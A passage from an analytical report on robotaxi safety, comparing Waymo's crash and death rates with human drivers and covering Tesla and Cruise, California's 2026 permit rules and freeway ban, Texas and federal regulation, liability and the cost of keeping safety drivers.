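| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

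Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For both groups, it counts the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes themselves. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

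Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead by driving cautiously, but it has less control over whether the vehicle behind hits it.

Waymo has reported a larger reduction in serious crashes, compared with human drivers, with each update. In February 2026 it told Senator Markey of a 90% reduction over 127 million miles, a distance it had reached by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo later reported 92% over 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% over 220 million. If the human rate was about the same each time, each figure works out to roughly three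 serious crashes, so the percentage rose because Waymo added miles without adding serious crashes to its count.

That count may be incomplete. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms that it was, and marks it as unknown until the report arrives. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm's web page, reports four Waymo crashes labelled as serious with hospitalisation in NHTSA's data for June 2025 to July 2026. Even if none of these is among Waymo's three, the total of seven would still be 88% lower than the figure for human drivers.

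### What outside researchers found

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It covers all companies' automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had reported even slight contacts, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in only 22% of them.

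Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60 to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results for cyclists were inconclusive because Waymo had only three crashes with them.

Waymo's own researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises two of these studies, led by Kristofer Kusano. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at junctions, as in the latest data.

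Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence, because people file them against Waymo when they think it should pay for the damage. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in their follow-up over 25.3 million miles, property claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

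*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag, and found that other drivers made serious mistakes in many of them. The same newsletter's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed an earlier group of 45 and found that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off in Austin. A safety driver could have done little about the wheel.

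### Deaths

Three people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by the end of August 2026, according to Reyes. Investigators have not established that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

| Crash | What happened | What is known about fault |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 19 January 2025 | A speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo | Police arrested the speeding driver |
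| Tempe, 14 September 2025 | A motorcycle hit the back corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn; another car then hit the rider | Police sought a hit-and-run charge against the second driver; fault for the first impact is unresolved |
| Dallas, 7 August 2026 | An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him against an empty Waymo | Police say the SUV hit him first; he was outside a crosswalk |

The San Francisco case is the clearest. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such cases, the car was travelling at about 95 mph and the Waymo was stopped at a red light. In Tempe, the account of the first impact comes from Waymo's own report.

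In both the Dallas crash and the Cruise crash of October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) gives the police account of the Dallas crash. Waymo reported that its car detected the man, slowed and touched him at about 5 mph.

A fourth crash may belong on the list. On 16 November 2026 a speeding driver hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and went to hospital in a critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

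Other companies' driverless cars have added few deaths to the total. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in any company's crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The Tempe crash was the only fatal one any company reported between June 2025 and July 2026, according to Reyes. Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 does not count here because the Uber car that hit her had a safety driver.

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives recent national rates of 1.1 to 1.4, or three to four deaths over the same distance. These rates count each death once, even if several vehicles were involved, so they are a poor match for a list of every fatal crash involving a Waymo.

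A better comparison uses Teoh and colleagues' data, in which human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had been involved in two by the end of June, not counting the later Dallas crash.

Two fatal crashes is fewer than the six expected of human drivers, but a fleet that crashed fatally at the same rate as humans would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 20% more. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to show a difference in deaths, and it does not publish a separate result for them.

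With three fatal crashes, Waymo would need to have driven about 350 million miles before we could be 95% confident that it was no worse than human drivers on this measure. At the 3.9 million miles a week it averaged in the spring, it would have reached that in late November 2026. So there may be just about enough evidence on deaths by now, unless there have been more fatal crashes. It is already reassuring that nobody has shown a Waymo to have started a fatal crash, and that serious injuries, which often result from the same kinds of crash, have fallen so much.

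### Is the average human driver the right comparison?

The human benchmark includes people who drive while drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that this sets too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe". A city replacing taxis with robotaxis might reasonably want to compare them with sober professional drivers. Waymo replies that nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate for such drivers, and that its comparison shows what happens when its cars join today's traffic.

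The objection that the human figures include drunk drivers matters most for deaths. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing those would reduce the expected number from six to between three and four, and Waymo's two would then be unremarkable. But alcohol cannot explain the results for injuries. Even if we also removed 41% of human injury crashes, which is probably too many, Waymo would still have 70% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

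The choice of streets has a larger effect. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Teoh and colleagues' police-reported rates are almost the same after Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, at 1.96 and 2.54. In San Francisco, however, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, while Teoh and colleagues' corrected rate is only 1.87.

This is partly because Teoh and colleagues count the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, since dense streets have more crashes. But it more than triples the benchmark for San Francisco, which accounts for almost a third of Waymo's miles. With Teoh and colleagues' corrected rates for the four cities they studied, Waymo would have 68% fewer injury crashes, not 82%. Its cars still look much safer, but the percentage depends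 heavily on San Francisco.

### Are Waymo's roads and trips easier?

Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo drives only on city roads it has already mapped. Both comparisons exclude freeways, so they don't measure how safe Waymo is there. This gap is important because Waymo's cars kept entering freeway construction zones.

Waymo's cars may also drive less on fast roads, where crashes are deadlier, which would make the estimate of six fatal crashes too high. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, compared with a fifth of the human crashes. However, Waymo's cars do not seem to drive at easier hours, since about 41% of their crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

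Robotaxis also drive many miles with nobody inside, which makes them look safer than they are when judged by injury counts. Jang found that empty cars explained about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often crashes injured someone. But airbags open whether or not the car is carrying a passenger, and Waymo has 82% fewer crashes in which one opens. Empty cars also cannot explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists.

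The miles a robotaxi drives empty reduce its safety benefit. Riders pay for only about 56% of its miles, so it drives 1.8 miles for every mile it carries someone. For a person who would otherwise have driven their own car, this means injury crashes per mile of their trip fall by about 68%, not 82%. If the robotaxi replaces an ordinary taxi, which also drives empty, the reduction stays close to 82%.

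### Do the reports miss crashes?

NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes and 60% of property-damage crashes to the police, while a robotaxi company must report both kinds. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for this. Without that correction, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

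A harder objection is that Waymo runs the main analysis itself. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Anyone can download the list of crashes, the mileage and the benchmarks from Waymo, and the IIHS researchers reached a similar conclusion by a different method. But they also had to use Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions.

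Jang's study found that in at least 7.5% of injury crashes, the company's written account omitted an injury recorded elsewhere on the form. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model working from the written accounts identified only seven of these. Such accounts could also mislead reviews of who was at fault, including Understanding AI's. Counts of injuries and airbag deployments are more reliable because they depend less on how a company describes the crash.

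Waymo would have to hide more than 800 injury crashes to reverse the result, which would be hard because many of them would also appear in police reports, hospital records or insurance claims. Cruise's case, which was settled without a conviction, still shows that a company can submit a false report, so independent checks of mileage and crash records would be worthwhile.

Crash figures also leave out some harm. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance, as happened during the San Francisco power cut, the figures do not include any harm the delay causes the patient.

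### What if every car has the same fault?

A confidence interval is calculated as if crashes were separate events with a stable level of risk. That assumption fails when a faulty software update changes the risk in thousands of cars at once, as the school-bus violations showed can happen. If an update made Waymo's cars ten times as likely as human drivers to be involved in a fatal crash, the fleet would have nearly one such crash a week at four million miles a week. Human drivers driving the same distance would have one about every 11 weeks.

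Waymo's past results include whatever faults its cars have had, and the company can repair the whole fleet once it understands a problem. It also combines the results from all its software versions because smaller groups would have too few crashes to compare. This is a sensible way to measure the cars' overall effect on safety, but the average cannot show that next month's update will be as safe as the last one. To protect against a bad update, Waymo has to test it first and release it to a few cars before the rest.

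### Tesla's miles without monitors

Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than one million miles without a safety monitor by early September 2026 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Over a million miles, human drivers in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied would be involved in about 0.02 fatal crashes. Even if Tesla's cars were ten times as deadly, they would have about an 80% chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

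The figures are also weak evidence about injuries. Human drivers in Austin have 1.42 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, so they would drive a million miles without one about a quarter of the time. Tesla would need roughly two million miles without an injury crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

Human drivers in Austin would have about 14 injury crashes in 10 million miles, which is enough for a useful comparison. But the 10 million "autonomous" miles that Tesla announced in December may include some with a human monitor on board.

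The crash reports give some reason for concern. Motorhead calculates from NHTSA's latest data that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have been increasing faster than its mileage. Tesla's earlier rate with monitors on board, about one crash every 57,000 miles, was also concerning. But that rate includes minor contacts, so it isn't directly comparable with the rate of police-reported human crashes. A fair test needs Tesla's driverless mileage for each city and month, and the crashes during those miles.

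### Why Waymo's record does not cover other companies

Tesla's and Waymo's driverless robotaxis differ in their sensors, software, tests, remote staff and rules for releasing updates. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results for Waymo may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo in new places.

Cruise's driverless cars appear to have crashed far more often than Waymo's or human drivers. The IIHS researchers counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. If the five million miles Cruise had announced by October 2023 were all driverless, that is about eight crashes per million miles. Waymo had 1.56 per million miles in San Francisco, where most of Cruise's crashes happened, and human drivers in the wider urban area had 2.40. The Cruise estimate is rough, and the dense streets where it operated may explain some of its gap with human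 drivers. They explain much less well why its rate was about five times Waymo's in the same city.

Some strengths do seem to extend beyond Waymo. In rear-end crashes serious enough to meet Jang's threshold, automated cars were hit from behind far more often than they hit the vehicle in front. This remained true when Jang excluded Waymo, although few crashes were left to study. But the result describes only the kinds of crash that happen, not how often they happen, so a company's cars could do well on this measure and still crash far too often.

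Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised miles. Only Waymo now publishes enough data to calculate a driverless crash rate, so Zoox and Tesla passengers cannot check whether their robotaxi crashes less often than human drivers do.

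## Who can require a driver or take cars off the road?

In the United States, each state decides whether a robotaxi may drive on its roads with nobody at the wheel. The federal government regulates the vehicle and can make a company fix a defect, but it does not license drivers. California asks companies for a lot of evidence before they remove the safety driver, while Texas did not require a permit until recently.

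### California's permits

California's DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026. A company must now get three DMV permits in sequence, plus permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. The table draws on the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, which covers testing, and its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, which covers deployment (ordinary commercial use).

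| Stage | What a robotaxi company needs first | Can it charge fares? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Trials under controlled conditions, a safety case, trained drivers and proof that it can pay $5 million in damages | No |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles on public roads with a safety driver | No |
| Deployment | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, a safety case, and records of crashes, hard braking and stranded cars | Only with a CPUC permit |
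| Passenger service | A DMV permit and a plan for passengers' safety | Yes, with the CPUC's deployment permit |

Few companies get through all the stages. By June 2026, 36 had permits to test with a driver, six had received permits for driverless testing and three had received permits for driverless deployment, according to the California State Assembly's background paper for a hearing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

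The mileage requirements are too low to show that a car is safe. Waymo's safety drivers in Phoenix averted a contact once every 226,000 miles. At that rate, there is an 80% chance that 50,000 miles would include no such intervention. A fleet with twice the injury crash rate of Waymo's benchmark for human drivers would still have about a two-in-three chance of completing the driverless stage without an injury crash.

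The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case. For almost a decade, federal regulators have encouraged companies to publish safety assessments, but these are voluntary and usually vague, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington. The safety case California requires must cover at least 14 areas. The DMV judges its substance and can bring in outside experts.

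A company needs fresh approval for seven kinds of change, including a new area, a new type of road, a new vehicle model or a top speed more than 15 mph higher. It must then drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. The seven do not include software updates, so the update that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses would not have needed approval under these rules. Longer operating hours do need approval, although they would change the cars' behaviour less than that update did.

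The DMV has also stopped collecting disengagement reports and now asks companies to report system failures, hard braking, mileage and "immobilizations". A stop counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops, but fewer than 64 ended that way, so a count of immobilizations would have left out nearly all of the disruption.

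### How the DMV restricts a permit

Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When it wanted fewer Cruise cars on the road in August 2023, it had to ask the company to agree. It had rarely used its powers. Besides Cruise, the California State Assembly lists only Pony.ai as having had a permit suspended or revoked. Pony.ai lost its permit after a driverless test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. A rounding error had shut down the automated driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV let Pony.ai return in 2022 only with a safety driver.

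The DMV can now reduce the number of cars a company runs, or restrict the hours, places, roads and weather in which they drive. It can also require a test driver or support staff in the car. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if the cars pose an "imminent hazard", if the company has misrepresented their safety, or if the automated system is under an open federal recall. The company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

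### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It stopped them in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones. Some had passed ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars to change their software after more than a dozen such incidents. Freeway rides resumed in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

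Despite the fix, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless rides and driverless testing on every freeway in California. Its spokesperson told KQED in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the DMV had found these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". The DMV had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents on 18 May, and Waymo had taken corrective action.

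The public learned of the ban only on 17 November. By then, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, to "evaluate our performance", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

Waymo said that nobody was hurt on US 101 and that its cars hit nothing. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept when three cars entered the same closure months after a recall meant to prevent this. The lack of injuries is not very reassuring either, since a car at freeway speed can easily kill a road worker. Waymo's crash record doesn't resolve the DMV's concern, because the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

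To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has not said how long that might take, and the ban still appeared to be in force in early December.

The DMV could have required a safety driver in each car instead. That would probably have prevented the incursions, since cones and closure signs are usually visible for several seconds. But safety drivers in Waymo's 2,100 or more cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles would cost about $1.4 million a day, at 20 hours a day and $32.50 an hour. They would also ride on city streets, where Waymo's record is good. The ban removed the known hazard at a much lower cost. Waymo can still test on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so it can gather the evidence the DMV wants.

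This kind of restriction works only when the danger is limited to a particular place or type of road. Cruise's cars could have dragged a person along any street, so keeping them off some roads would not have solved the problem.

### Texas

In 2017 Texas passed a law that allowed driverless cars and stopped cities from regulating them. As a result, Austin's school district could ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were catching buses, but could not require it to.

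A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get authorisation from the state's DMV before they run driverless cars commercially. Companies must declare, among other things, that their cars can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. They must also give the police a plan for dealing with the cars. The state can suspend the authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

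Texas relies on a company's own declaration before it starts and on officials to act when something goes wrong. Unlike California, it does not set a minimum number of test miles or judge a safety case. Companies can start sooner in Texas, but the first good evidence about their cars may come from crashes involving the public. California's extra steps are a partial protection at best, since Cruise had followed an earlier version of them.

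### The federal role

Car companies certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve models before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, not how well software drives. A company can ask for an exemption if its car lacks controls that a standard assumes a human driver will use.

NHTSA otherwise acts mainly after something goes wrong, by collecting crash reports, investigating defects and overseeing recalls. For a robotaxi, a recall is usually a software update, so the cars can stay on the road. Waymo recalled its cars over how they drove around school buses and again over how they drove in construction zones, and in both cases the violations continued after the update. The California DMV's order is stricter because Waymo has to show that its fix works before the cars return to freeways.

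If NHTSA stopped requiring crash reports, California would still require companies to send them to the DMV in the same format. But federal law may override some of the state's rules. Covington identifies two that might be overridden because they concern the vehicle's design: the requirements for a two-way voice link and for an indicator that shows when the automated system is on.

A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would give the federal government more power over automated cars. It would require a safety case, raise the limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year for each manufacturer, and prevent states from setting their own performance standards for the cars. A single national standard would spare companies from satisfying 50 states. But if the bill overrode permits like California's, NHTSA would have to take over the job of state officials, who can ban one company from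 one kind of road within a week.

### Attempts to keep a person on board

California's legislature has voted to require a human in automated lorries, though not in robotaxis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2023 because existing law already gave the state enough authority, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The DMV's April 2026 rules then allowed driverless lorries on public roads, but companies must first complete 500,000 miles at each stage, ten times the figure for cars. The California Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, has promised legal action.

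Some of the resistance has come from cities. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to expand, citing cars that had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. Boston city councillors proposed in 2025 that every automated vehicle carry a human safety operator. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing a limited robotaxi service outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February 2026.

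Supporters of these measures want to protect drivers' jobs, but they also have good safety arguments. A person on board can brake when the software misses something, move a stranded car out of an ambulance's way and stop a car from driving off after a collision. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which the California State Assembly cites, 81% of Americans said they were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. But 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns, so many people may accept rules that don't require a driver in each car.

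Opponents argue that delay leads to more deaths. As a rough estimate from the earlier crash figures, if Waymo's whole fleet stopped for a month and its passengers drove themselves, there would be about 25 more injury crashes, including about two that caused a serious injury or death. This estimate allows for the miles that Waymo's cars drive empty, but it would be lower if some passengers took a bus or stayed at home.

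A permanent safety driver would also be a very expensive way to make Waymo's cars safer. Safety drivers would have cost about $590 million over the company's 271.3 million driverless miles. Even if they had prevented all 183 injury crashes, that would be $3.2 million per crash, and nearly half were rear-end crashes, many of which a safety driver could not have prevented. If they had prevented all three serious crashes, the cost would be almost $200 million for each of those. US transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $14 million.

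But these calculations use results that Waymo had only after it removed the driver. They do not apply to a company that has not published its record, and letting Cruise's cars run without a safety driver probably caused more crashes than it prevented. The case for requiring a safety driver is therefore strongest for new companies, new kinds of road and cars with a known fault. Waymo's results are evidence against permanently requiring one in every robotaxi.

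### Rules for remote staff

California's 2026 rules also cover remote workers. A remote driver needs a state permit, a good driving record and three years with a licence. A remote agent who only advises needs a valid licence and training for each type of request. Both must be able to stop the car in its path and keep it there. That ability might have cut short the last few seconds of the Cruise dragging incident.

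The rules also respond to the power cut, when city staff spent up to 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency services within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's request.

The DMV set no limit on signal delay or on the number of cars per agent, which Chinese regulators once capped. Companies only have to explain how they decide how many agents they need. A taxi driver in California must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day, but the California State Assembly points out that no such rule applies to remote drivers of robotaxis. The DMV has confirmed that agents can hold a foreign driving licence, so Waymo can continue to use its agents in the Philippines.

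In March 2026 Senator Markey announced that he was preparing a bill to set national rules on where remote agents work, their qualifications, signal delay and what companies must report (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Compulsory reporting would be the most useful of these, since all seven companies he asked refused to say how often their agents help. The case for restricting where agents work is weaker, because the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan.

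### Britain's alternative

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national system, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027. Cars must drive at least as safely as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than average human driving. A named company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. A journey with no human in charge also needs a licensed operator, who must deal with any problems on the way.

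The Act gives British local authorities more power than Austin or San Francisco has, because a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information. Senior managers can be personally guilty, and could face prison for a false report like the one that led Cruise to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge.

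### Who pays after a crash?

When a taxi driver causes a crash, the victim can claim against the driver and usually the taxi firm. When a driverless robotaxi causes one, the obvious party to sue is the company that runs it, which often wrote the software too. But American victims generally have to prove that the company was negligent or that its product was defective. They may have to hire experts to find the fault in software that only the company fully understands.

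California requires each deployed car to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years. This should help victims, but the rule does not explicitly require data from after the impact, when Cruise's car caused some of the worst harm.

Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen have proposed a simpler test. A court would hold the manufacturer liable if a careful human driver would not have done what the car did. In the Cruise case, the victim would have had a strong claim over the dragging, since Cruise's own consultants agreed that an attentive driver would not have driven on. Her claim over the first impact would have been less certain.

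Britain makes it easier still for the victim to get paid. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, so the victim does not have to find the software fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Insurance gives companies a reason to make their cars safer, because premiums rise with claims, but not much reason to keep a safety driver. Cruise paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car dragged. If a company paid $10 million for every death, then at the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it would pay 11 cents a mile, while a safety driver costs $2.17 a mile. Counting deaths alone, a safety driver who prevented every death would save the company money only if the cars would otherwise be more than about 20 times as deadly as human drivers.

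Juries can award much more. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 death involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, even though a human was at the wheel. Most of the award was meant to punish the company. If a company paid that much for every death, it would pay $2.65 a mile, which is more than a safety driver costs. But awards of that size are rare, and a company usually pays little or nothing when someone else caused the crash.

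Some harm never leads to a claim. For example, a patient may be unable to prove that a stalled robotaxi worsened their injuries by delaying an ambulance. California's police can now send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set fine. The company has to forward the notice to the DMV, usually within 72 hours, and the police do not have to send the DMV a copy. After Cruise's false reports, it seems unwise to rely on companies to pass on evidence against themselves.

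Losing a permit is a much greater threat to a company than a fine. Cruise's fines and penalties came to $2.1 million, while the suspension eliminated nearly all its income and any chance of expanding on schedule.

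## Did cost decide when the driver was removed?

Every robotaxi company had a financial reason to remove the safety driver, but this does not show that money determined when it did so or how much risk it accepted. The general claim is that cost pressure makes companies drop human review even where mistakes can kill. For robotaxis, that claim could mean any of those in this table.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
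|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | The company wanted the driver out to save money | Business plans that work only without a driver | Plans that also work with a driver on board |
| Timing | Costs or revenue targets set the date | A date fixed before the safety results were in, or tied to funding or sales | Long delays at the company's own expense |
| Standard | The company accepted more danger than it otherwise would have | A safety target lowered or missed, or warnings overruled for commercial reasons | A target set in advance and met |

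One claim can be true without the others. A company in a hurry can hire more engineers instead of settling for weaker evidence, and a company with plenty of money can still put a dangerous car on the road because it overrates its software.

It is easy to prove that companies had a financial motive to remove the driver. GM assumed that nobody would be driving when it forecast a dollar a mile, and Vogt told investors that a robotaxi could work 20 hours a day when a human could not. But whether a company acts on this motive depends on what it expects to lose. Most taxi firms replace their brake pads, for example, even though they would save money by never doing so.

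### The break-even death rate

American officials judge safety measures by comparing their cost with the "value of a statistical life". It adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and is not the price of any particular person's life. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated each year, now puts it at $14.2 million. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2025. Multiplying the two gives 15.6 cents a mile as the cost of deaths from ordinary human driving.

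A safety driver costs $2.17 a mile, about 14 times the cost of deaths per mile in human driving. If we count only deaths and assume that a safety driver would prevent all of them, removing the driver saves more than the deaths cost until the car kills people at about 14 times the human rate.

The choice of year makes little difference to the break-even. The 2024 figures of 1.19 deaths and $13.7 million put it at 13 times the human rate. It rises to 15 with the rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The value placed on a life matters more. When that value was $9.1 million, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) told analysts to also test values of $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Varying today's value by the same proportions would put the break-even between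 10 and 24 times the human rate.

Fourteen times the human rate is about 15 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would have been about 41 deaths over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by the end of June 2026. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) reports Koopman's estimate that sober drivers go about 200 million miles per death. The break-even rate is about 31 times the rate for sober drivers.

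### Adding injuries and property damage

Deaths are only part of the harm that crashes do. The calculation can include the rest if we write it as a formula:

break-even multiple = *d* / (*p* × *h*)

Here *d* is the safety driver's cost per mile, *h* is the cost of crashes per mile at the human crash rate, and *p* is the share of that cost a safety driver would prevent.

Kalra and Paddock give a figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes go unreported, and if the same is true of injuries, the total is about 113. Most are minor. If the average injury counts as 2% of a death, or $284,000, injuries add 32 cents a mile. Property damage adds another 5 cents, assuming $5,000 per damaged vehicle and ten damaged vehicles per million miles, which is roughly the human rate in Waymo's cities after correcting for unreported crashes.

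The last column of the table uses the 59% of contacts that Waymo's safety drivers prevented around Phoenix.

| Harm counted | Cost per mile at the human rate | Break-even if a safety driver prevents all of it | Break-even if a safety driver prevents 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 16 cents | 14 times the human rate | 24 times |
| Deaths and injuries | 48 cents | 4.5 times | 8 times |
| Deaths, injuries and property damage | 53 cents | 4 times | 7 times |

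The 2% is an assumption. At 5%, the break-even for all harm falls from about 4 times the human rate to about 2. It also falls to about 2 if the safety driver earns only New York's minimum rate for ride-hailing drivers.

Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do, so under any of these assumptions, the harm a safety driver could still prevent amounts to well under 53 cents a mile.

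By the earlier rough estimate, Cruise's driverless cars crashed about 3.4 times as often as human drivers in the San Francisco area. If deaths and injuries rose in the same proportion, removing a driver who cost $2.17 a mile would have saved barely enough to outweigh the added harm. The result would reverse if the driver cost less or injuries were given a higher value. Because Cruise's cars come close to passing this cost test, it is too lenient to serve as a safety standard.

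### Why high stakes do not keep a person in the car

A company pays a safety driver for every mile, but fatal mistakes are very rare, so their seriousness doesn't necessarily lead the company to pay someone for longer to catch them. Human drivers cover about 91 million miles for each death. Safety drivers for that distance would work six million hours and cost $197 million. Even if they prevented the death, that would be 14 times the official value of preventing it.

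On cost alone, even severe mistakes justify human review only if they are frequent or the review is cheap. Waymo's staffing fits this pattern. The company removed the people who watched every mile but kept remote agents, who cost about 9 cents a mile and mostly look when a car sends a request.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, similarly argues that automation in general loses most of its benefit if a person has to approve every decision. The person then either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to "a less safe solution". Uber's safety driver in Tempe had become little more than a rubber stamp. Waymo's outcome has been better than either, because the system that replaced its safety drivers has turned out to be safer than ordinary human driving, though Waymo could not have proved that in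 advance.

### Consent, trust and the permit

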